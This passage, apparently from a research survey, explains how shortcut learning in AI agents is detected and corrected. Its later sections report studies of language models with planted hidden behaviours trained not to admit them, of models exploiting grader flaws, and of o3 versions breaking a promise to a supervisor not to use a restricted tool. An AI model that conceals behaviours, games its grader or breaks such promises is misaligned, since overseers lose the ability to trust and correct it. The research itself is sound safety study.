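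Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of errors in systems with linear effects to poor experimental design, but this figure leaves out the observational records that the agents had also obtained. These systems had no hidden common causes, so an agent could also have found the direct causes by applying statistical adjustment to those records. If an error counts as a design error only when the agent's records could not support the right conclusion, design accounts for about 31% of the errors. In most of the remaining cases, the agent already had the evidence and failed to analyse it.

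*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest models a harder test, which includes hidden causes and misleading records. In its main task, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments to find which of about 25 controls to change, and by how much. Its answer is accepted if the repair recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent explains the cause well enough. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did very well when the question already specified what to compare, was below 4%.

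The models failed at different stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a control that acts on the true cause in isolation in 59% of cases, and in the right direction in only 44%. In some systems a confounder reverses the correlation, so an agent that follows the records would turn the control the wrong way. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in almost 90% of cases, but tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half of their investigations. Agents that tried a working repair nearly always recommended it. Only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation, so an agent can repair a system by trial and error and still have a wrong causal model of it.

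A simple program that ranks controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them repaired about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The correlations provided useful candidates, and the experiments ruled out the false ones. The program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

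Neither the program nor the agents could handle two independent causes. No model repaired more than 6% of such systems, and the agents rarely recommended changes for both causes. They did equally badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random so that general knowledge would not help. In a real greenhouse, what an agent has read about plants could help it narrow the search, but could also mislead it.

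## Detecting reliance on a false cause

Testers usually hold back a random fifth of the data and measure a trained model's accuracy on it. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, points out that this cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well on the training data and the held-out data. To detect a shortcut, a tester has to use data in which the suspected cue no longer correlates with the right decision, or look inside the model.

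Any other test that leaves the correlation intact has the same problem. Suppose testers change the colours, monsters and layout of CoinRun levels but leave the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that has only learned to run right will still pass. The result shows that the agent copes with those changes, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle others, such as moving the coin.

### Matched pairs

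The most direct test changes only the suspected cue:

1. Make two versions of each input, one with the cue and one without, and keep everything else the same.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Count the pairs in which the decision changes, separately for each direction.

Suppose a tester takes 200 questions that need no web search and adds an irrelevant tag to one copy of each. The agent's decision about whether to search changes in 36 pairs. In 30 of them it searches only with the tag, and in 6 only without it. The tag therefore raises the search rate by (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points. If the tag had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from that:

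(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576/36 = 16.

If there were no effect, a value this high would occur about once in 16,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 6 to 18 points. Yang and colleagues used pairs like these to measure spurious tool use.

An average can hide the effect of a cue that pushes different inputs in different directions. If the tag had caused 18 searches and prevented 18 others, the average effect would be zero even though 36 decisions had changed. But a language model's output is partly random, so some decisions would change even between two runs of the same version. To separate the tag's effect from this randomness, the tester has to run each version several times and check whether decisions differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

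If no decision changes in 200 pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that the cue changes fewer than 1.5% of decisions on questions of that kind. The test covers only a cue the tester has thought of, so researchers have built systems that look for candidate cues automatically.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns in the training texts, each written as a short program that returns true or false. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

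One study tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical test, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a label by ten in the data. A strong correlation in the training data therefore does not show that a model relies on it.

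On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested affected BERT's judgement of whether a review was positive. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words that express sentiment are relevant to the task and so aren't a false cue. However, the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so BERT could rely heavily on these words and still pass whenever a rewrite replaced one with another of the same sentiment.

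Rewriting a text is also an imperfect intervention. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. A rewrite can change other properties of the text, and the system often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate what any one pattern contributes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from odd behaviour instead of patterns in the data. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of them from real users. A language model flags an unexpected behaviour, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and minimum. After CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the error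 in only 1 of 30. An investigation costs about one or two dollars. CHIVE is likely to miss a shortcut that leads to ordinary, correct responses, because nothing about them looks unexpected.

### Altered environments

In a game or simulator, a tester can hide, freeze or move one object, as in the Pong experiments. The tester needs control over the environment, and the change should preferably make the task no harder. Blüml and colleagues have built more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games, most of them simplifications. Even IMPALA, which had coped well with the change to Pong, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

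No tester can try every combination of changes, though Richens and Everitt's procedure for recovering a causal model from an agent's choices assumes an observer who can impose any shift. If a game has ten objects and each can be left alone, hidden, frozen or moved, there are 4¹⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 altered versions. Testing each for 30 episodes would take more than 31 million episodes. Changing only one object at a time gives 30 versions, and changing one or two gives 435.

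Changing one object at a time can miss an agent's reliance on a false cue if the agent can use a second false cue instead. If the opponent's paddle in Pong had a shadow, hiding only the paddle or only the shadow might not change the score, while hiding both would reveal that the agent relies on them. It therefore makes sense to test pairs of objects that could replace each other, even if there is no time to test all pairs.

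If only one thing is changed at a time, the best choices are objects that move together with something the agent should be tracking. In Pong, the first choice would be the opponent's paddle. A change is also more informative if the correct response to it is clear, and more urgent to test if it is likely to happen in use.

Replaying recorded episodes can show whether a correlation in an agent's data is spurious. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) does this for the stored experiences that language-model agents consult. To test whether a third variable, C, explains the correlation between X and Y, the researchers first check whether the correlation disappears when they adjust for C statistically, then replay the episodes in a simulator with C fixed. They count the correlation as spurious only if both checks support this explanation. But the correlation would also disappear if X affected Y through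 C, so the tester needs to know that C is not an effect of X.

### Checking an explicit causal model

If an agent plans with an explicit causal graph, a tester can check the graph itself against data. The graph implies that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of all other variables it does not affect. The tester can check these independences in observational data, but it is hard to say how many violations should count against the graph. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, found that graphs generally accepted as correct violated 8% of the implied independences in data on proteins, 22% in data from a cloud service and 50% in data on cars. Hidden common causes and errors in the independence tests can both produce violations.

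They therefore compare the graph with copies of itself in which they have shuffled the variable names:

1. Count the violations for the original graph and for many shuffled copies.
2. Check how many copies imply exactly the same independences as the original. If more than 5% do, this method cannot test the graph.
3. Otherwise, reject the graph if more than 5% of the copies have as few violations as it does.

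The accepted graphs passed on all three datasets. Simulated experts' graphs were rejected on average once the number of wrong arrows reached half the number of true ones. On the protein data, a graph learned by NOTEARS did no better than the shuffled copies. Doing better than random is a low standard, and Eulig and colleagues call a graph that meets it "corroborated (but not verified)". Passing is even weaker evidence when a program such as PC built the graph from many of the same independences.

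A graph can pass this check and still give the wrong effect for an intervention. Suppose the agent's model is the chain X → C → Y from the first section, but the true graph is X ← C → Y. Both graphs imply only one independence, between X and Y given C, so the model passes. But it predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.82 after setting X to 1, when the true probability is 0.5.

If the model is right, a tester who sets X to 1 twenty times should see Y = 1 about 16 times. The tester will typically see it about 10 times. If the model were right, a count of 10 or lower would occur in only about one in 900 such experiments.

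Some interventions don't expose the error. If the tester sets C to 1 and records only Y, both models predict Y = 1 with probability 0.9. The tester should also use interventions that weren't used to fit the model, since a model can reproduce the experiments it was fitted to and still be wrong about others. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) surveyed 91 papers and found that 21 skipped this check, evaluating their methods only by how well they fitted observational data.

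Where experiments are impossible, an accident can sometimes replace them. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, test a graph with a single unusual event, using the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a database fails and a web page that depends on it becomes extremely slow. If the graph has no path from the database to the page, it treats the slowness as a coincidence, say one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With three components besides the database, the probability that at least one would behave so strangely by chance is

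1 − (1 − 0.0001)³ ≈ 0.0003,

so the tester can reject the graph. The method limits how often it rejects a correct graph. It requires knowing where the trouble started, or at least how many places it could have started in, and knowing how each component normally behaves given its causes. It is also unlikely to detect wrong arrows in parts of the system that the event did not reach.

### Disagreement between models

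If several rules fit the training data, models trained on that data may learn different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that language models trained identically except for the random seed could differ substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts. A tester can therefore train several models that fit the data equally well and look for inputs on which they disagree.

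Ordinary retraining may produce no disagreement, because every copy may learn the same easy shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) therefore trains one network with several outputs, or heads. Each head is trained to predict the training labels correctly but to differ from the other heads on new, unlabelled data. In the example of cows on grass, one head might learn to recognise the animal and another the grass. They would disagree about a cow on a beach, and a person could label that picture to find out which head to use.

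The method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular cue, but it needs unlabelled data in which the cue and the true cause sometimes appear without each other. If every new picture also shows a cow on grass, the pictures provide no meaningful basis for the two heads to disagree. A disagreement also doesn't show which model is right, or whether either is. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the number of different models that fit equally well to measure how far the data are from determining one answer. It doesn't treat this as a pass-or-fail test, because in all but the simplest tasks more than one model fits equally well.

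### Inspecting the network

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model's explanations of its own answers. A probe recovered a cue from the model's activations with an R² above 0.9, but altering the activations along the probe's direction changed the explanation no more than altering them along a control direction that carried no information about the cue.

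Probes can learn shortcuts too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that they often recognise a concept accurately by relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, which people or language models can then label. Researchers can test a feature by ablation, setting it to zero and measuring what changes. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark in which a classifier learns to predict people's professions from such features, using training data where gender correlates with profession. The researchers remove the features that encode gender and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. If the accuracy improves, the classifier had relied on gender, and the autoencoder had kept gender sufficiently separate from profession. As with matched pairs, the tester has to name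 the suspected cue first.

Ablation can also locate the parts of a network that respond to a cue. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), distracting details in physics problems lowered a language model's confidence. Removing four attention heads (components that pass information between words) more than reversed this drop for one kind of detail. One of the four heads accounted for almost all of the effect. Accuracy on other problems hardly changed, going from 70.0% to 71.3%. The same ablation worked for a second kind of detail but had little effect on four of the five problems with a third kind.

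Changing activations can also put the network in a state that no real input produces, and trigger a mechanism it does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) proposes to test for this by planting pathways that stay inactive on every ordinary prompt in its benchmark.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examine what structure a network applies when it learns something new. Their inductive-bias probe works as follows:

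1. Choose a world model that the network might have learned, such as the state of the board in a game.
2. Create many small datasets in which the label depends only on that state, for example by giving each possible board a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on each dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state receive the same prediction, and whether inputs with different states often receive different ones.

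A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, but when it learned new tasks, it often treated similar physical states differently and different ones alike. It was then trained to predict the force on each planet, and a search for a formula that described its predictions gave a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended only on a mass, not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

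In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. Li and colleagues' earlier experiment showed that an Othello network used an internal board to predict moves. The two results are compatible because a network can use the board for the task it was trained on without relying on it in new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards, so the networks may have kept only what they needed to predict legal moves.

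The network failed on orbits partly because of how it received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network never accurately learned which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions it could see. With two positions, a probe recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998.

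The network with the longer history predicted better in ordinary conditions. But if something pushed a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the old positions would continue the old orbit, while a rule based on force would need only two positions after the push to predict the new one. Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes, which do not show whether the network would apply the force law to a new task. They also had to know in advance which quantities to look for.

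### How often tests find planted cues

To measure how well a test works, researchers plant a false cue and check whether the test finds it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation this way and found them ineffective when the user did not already know the cue. Methods that highlight parts of the input could also wrongly indicate that a model relied on a false cue.

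Recent methods for narrow classifiers have done better. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. For the fourth, the sound of wind, it found only "a continuous sound". *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that its method detected 79% of planted shortcuts, with no false alarms on datasets without them. Both papers added distinct cues to the data, so natural ones may be harder to find.

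For language models, the closest measurements are of hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, rather than shortcuts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 such behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An automated investigator questioned each model and made up to ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation. Sparse autoencoders helped little, but the best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

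The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but it gave little or no advantage on models that had learned it from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The researchers screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, so the perfect score applies to strong behaviours.

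Tools that help find planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, had helped find planted behaviours in earlier work, but none improved these predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but when the cue did cause the behaviour, one tool's output identified the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

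## Correcting a false causal model

After finding a false cue, developers still have to correct the agent's reliance on it. They can change the agent's inputs, training data, training objective or trained network. Nearly all of these corrections add information that the original training lacked, such as which inputs matter or what happens in a rare case, so how well they work depends heavily on where that information comes from.

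### Changing the inputs

The most direct correction is to withhold the cue. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The agent normally receives four inputs: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The researchers added eight inputs that encoded the best action during training but became random noise in the test. They trained one PPO agent on all twelve inputs and another on the original four.

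| Version of the task | 12 inputs: training, test | 4 inputs: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416, 15 | 500, 500 |
| Pole twice as long | 460, 23 | 487, 487 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 490, 14 | 346, 347 |

The agents with four inputs scored the same in both conditions because a network cannot respond to inputs it never receives. But the researchers picked those four inputs by hand, knowing which eight they had added, so the study shows how much harm the shortcut does but not how to find it. De Haan and colleagues' search over masks can find the right inputs, but it requires trial episodes or questions to an expert.

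With the heavy pole, withholding the extra inputs lowered the training score from 490 to 346. If the cues fail in a share p of episodes, the agent with all the inputs averages 490 − 476p, which is better than 346 when p is below about 30%. In the other two versions, the agent with four inputs did better even while the cues worked.

When a hidden common cause is the problem, the agent may need an extra input instead. In another of the survey's experiments, the best dose of a drug is 1 − U, where U is a patient's hidden sensitivity. The physicians in the logged data chose doses using a biased estimate of U. A policy that received a noisy but unbiased measurement of U earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for a policy without it. Only part of this gain can come from correcting the physicians' bias, because the measurement also helps the agent match the dose to each patient. It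 would therefore have helped even if the data had come from a randomised trial.

The survey's experiments with a hidden variable that stays fixed for a whole episode have a similar problem. An agent that inferred the variable from the episode's history succeeded 98.7% of the time on average, compared with 74.7% for a standard agent without memory. A standard agent with memory would have been a fairer comparison.

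### Choosing the next experiment

Some experiments are better than others at distinguishing causal graphs that fit the same data. The first section described three graphs that produce identical records: X → C → Y, X ← C → Y and Y → C → X, where each link copies with probability 0.9. Suppose an agent considers them equally likely and can set one variable to 1, then observe the other two.

If it sets C to 1, the graphs make different predictions:

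- Under X → C → Y, the probability of a 1 is 0.5 for X and 0.9 for Y.
- Under X ← C → Y, it is 0.9 for both.
- Under Y → C → X, it is 0.9 for X and 0.5 for Y.

Suppose the result is X = 0 and Y = 1. The three graphs give this result probabilities of 0.45, 0.09 and 0.05, so the probability of the first graph rises from 33% to 0.45/0.59 ≈ 76%.

To compare experiments before running any, the agent can calculate the expected information gain of each:

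H(average of the graphs' predictions) − average of H(each graph's prediction).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and both averages weight the graphs by their current probabilities. The gain is zero if all the graphs predict the same thing. It is largest when each graph makes a definite prediction that differs from the others.

| Experiment | Gain about which graph is right | Gain about whether X affects Y |
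|---|---|---|
| Record without intervening | 0 | 0 |
| Set X to 1 | 0.125 bits | 0.125 bits |
| Set Y to 1 | 0.125 bits | 0.027 bits |
| Set C to 1 | 0.268 bits | 0.170 bits |

Setting C is the best first experiment even for an agent that only wants to know whether it should pay to set X. The agent starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the graph, so it will need to repeat the experiment several times, recalculating the gains as it goes.

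An agent that also seeks reward while it learns has a different problem, because the most informative intervention may not bring the most reward. Bareinboim and colleagues treat choosing whether and where to intervene for the best outcome as a separate learning task.

The calculation also depends on the list of candidate graphs. If a hidden variable drives both X and Y and no candidate includes it, more experiments will only make the agent more confident in whichever wrong graph fits the data best. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so a program can usually consider only a small selection.

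### Reusing recorded data

An agent that learns from a fixed log cannot run experiments, but the log may already contain a few cases that break the false correlation. Ordinary training draws cases uniformly, so the network rarely sees them. Developers can give them more weight if they know what the false cue is. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for a way to do this without knowing the cue:

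1. Train several value networks on the same log.
2. For each recorded step, calculate how much the networks disagree about the advantage of an action.
3. Draw training cases in proportion to this disagreement, and update the scores from time to time.

Suppose 1% of the cases break the correlation and the networks disagree about them 20 times as much as about the others. Those cases then make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 17% of the training batches.

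Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated traffic light, a maze where the goal usually appears in the same position, and a racing game where successive actions are very similar. Uniform sampling also reduced the agents' reliance on false cues, but active sampling did so with significantly less training. The benefit depended on how well disagreement between the networks reflected real uncertainty. If all the networks learn the same shortcut and make the same predictions, the method cannot identify the cases that would expose it. It also cannot supply cases missing from the log, such as younger patients on treatment 0 in the first section's clinic.

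Counterfactual data augmentation creates missing cases by recombining parts of recorded ones. In the earlier example of two balls on separate tracks, a program can combine ball A's movement from one recording with ball B's from another. A thousand recorded steps yield a million combinations, in which the two balls' positions no longer correlate.

The recombined cases are only correct if the parts are independent. If the balls share a table, some combinations will show one ball passing through the other. A hidden common influence causes a subtler error. Suppose a shaking table adds noise of variance 1 to each ball's position, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The sum of the positions then has a noise variance of 3, but in the recombined data it is only 2. An agent trained on that data will underestimate how often both balls go off course in the same direction.

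To stop a Pong agent from using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, a program could paste in the paddle from another game. This might well teach the agent to watch the ball. But the pasted paddle would follow the ball from its original game, so a world model trained on this data would learn that the opponent ignores the ball. The program needs a causal graph to determine which parts it can recombine, and if that graph is wrong, the error will carry over into the new data.

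### Training for the worst case

Rare cases have little effect on average error. Suppose an animal classifier can learn one of two rules. The first uses the background and is wrong on 4% of pictures with the usual background and 40% of those with an unusual one. The second uses the animal's shape and is wrong on 10% of both. If unusual backgrounds make up a tenth of the training pictures, the first rule has an average error of 7.6%, compared with 10% for the second, so ordinary training selects the first. Training that minimises the error on the worst group selects the second, because its highest group error is 10% instead of 40%.

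This requires a group label for each picture. If a hidden variable determines the background, developers can instead train for the worst case over possible shifts in that variable, but they must decide how large a shift to allow. In the example, the second rule is better only if unusual backgrounds could come to make up more than a sixth of the pictures. Allowing larger shifts than will ever occur leads to a needlessly cautious choice, as with the minimax guarantee for causal predictors. Invariant risk minimisation, described earlier, also changes the objective.

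Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply worst-case training to whole levels of a game. Their objective is to

minimise over policies π the maximum over levels θ of [ best possible reward in θ − reward of π in θ ].

The difference in brackets is the regret. Some mazes have no solution, so the reward is zero whatever the agent does. A search for the level with the lowest reward would keep choosing these mazes, from which the agent learns nothing. A search for the highest regret avoids them because their regret is also zero.

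An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in any maze where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, the policy loses at most ε in any mixture of the levels. The result assumes the agent sees the whole level, and the bound is looser if it does not.

In practice, a program has to find the levels with high regret. The simpler of the two methods tested samples levels from the training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. The other also makes small random edits to these levels. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of the training levels, too few for ordinary training to work, all the regret-based methods still produced agents that went to the cheese. The editing method stayed robust in all three games at every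 positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, provided that it was given the best possible reward for each level.

When the program did not know the best possible reward in a level, it used the highest reward the agent had ever earned there as an estimate. If the agent has never solved a level, that estimate and the estimated regret are both zero, although the true regret may be large. This happened in a game with keys and chests, where the agent should collect only as many keys as it needs. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the levels that would have exposed the false goal. In this game, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

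Sampling cannot find a level that separates the two goals if no training level does. In that case, the editing method succeeded only when its edits could create such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in those levels, though a designer is most likely to misspecify the reward in rare cases.

### Removing a concept from the network

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, changes the network's internal activations while it learns. Developers first look for a direction v in the activations that represents the unwanted concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder. If v has length 1, they then replace each activation h during fine-tuning with

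h − (h · v) v.

Suppose an activation is h = (2, 1) and the concept's direction is the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · v = 2, and subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. If developers remove this component during training, the network cannot learn a rule that uses the concept, so it has to learn another rule that fits the data. After training, the developers stop removing the component. The network has the concept again, but the behaviour it has just learned should not depend on it.

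This method is attractive because it needs no examples in which the cue occurs without the true cause, or the true cause without the cue. Someone still has to recognise the unwanted concept among the network's features. The same information may also be present along other directions, and the network can learn to use those instead.

There is related evidence from models that have learned to think about how developers score them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic altered the model's activations to counteract its representation of the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using the representation. The reward may have fallen because the model exploited fewer flaws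 in the scoring, or because it lost information it needed for the tasks. Anthropic's intervention also differs from concept ablation fine-tuning, which concerns what a network learns while the concept is absent.

### When a correction causes a new error

Removing a cue can take useful information with it, as the earlier examples of the opponent's paddle in Pong and the feature X3 show.

A correction can also replace one shortcut with another. Suppose a classifier can label pictures by their colour, by the border around them, or by shape, which is the true cause. Colour gives the right label for 900 of 1,000 training pictures. The border gives the right label for 70% of those 900 and 95% of the other 100, and shape does so for 80% of both groups. To stop the classifier from using colour, a developer gives the two groups equal total weight. Colour's weighted accuracy is then 50%, shape's is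 80% and the border's is 82.5%, so a classifier that uses the most accurate feature would switch from colour to the border.

| Rule | Accuracy before reweighting | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 50% |
| Border | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Shape | 80% | 80% |

Before the correction, the border was a worse guide than shape. Afterwards it is the best of the three cues, because the correction gives more weight to pictures in which the border happens to be a good guide. A test with matched pairs that differ only in colour would show that the correction had succeeded, but it would not check whether the model now relies on the border. Developers therefore need to test again for reliance on other cues after each correction, including cues the model did not rely on before.

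### A cue in every training environment

Moving the coin in CoinRun works because the designer can separate the coin from the end of the level. Separating reward from the grader's approval is much harder, because the grader gives the reward in every training environment. A language model can learn to work out what the grader will approve and aim for that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

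As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' intentions behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which describe a world where the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and another party, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite.
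2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what someone else wants. If they mentioned only the grader's preference, a model could infer that users share it and adopt it for the users' sake. As a check, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

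They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

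On choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the late versions also followed the grader's preference more than the early ones did. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports results for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. For one model, the average difference on a style choice rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. The other, which had learned the behaviour less strongly, changed much less.

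The trend may not hold for every model. A small replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

The usual remedy for a false cue is to add environments where following it leads to a low reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will get a high reward in the new environments too. Minimax-regret training has the same weakness because it calculates regret from the reward. A model that always satisfies the grader has no regret in any level, however far its behaviour is from what the developers wanted. Satisfying the grader differs from doing what the developers wanted only where the grader makes a mistake, and in those cases training rewards satisfying the grader. Adding a second judge, such as the one that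 penalised unneeded tool calls, gives the model another grader to satisfy.

A reward-seeking model can be right that the grader's approval causes reward, yet wrong to treat that approval as equivalent to what the developers want. A more accurate causal model of the training process would not correct this mistake, and could make the reward-seeking model better at predicting the grader.

More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. The blog post *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the grader or does not. Suppose practice in one environment carries over to others at 10% strength for reasoning about the grader, which is useful everywhere, and at 1% for tricks that suit a single environment. With 101 environments, grader reasoning improves 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast in each environment as it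 would without carry-over, and the tricks improve twice as fast. Under such assumptions, even a habit that is very rare at first can become dominant if there are enough environments.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the grader helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as other skills. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help an agent that does think about it, which the post calls unrealistic. One reader objected that the model ignores how much training each skill takes, which could favour either kind of reasoning. The post proposes experiments to test the model but reports none.

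Measurements of real training runs could settle some of these questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it on several training pipelines. If developers can identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait, they can try to change that pressure instead of penalising the behaviour each time it appears. Penalising the behaviour might only teach the model what the grader checks.
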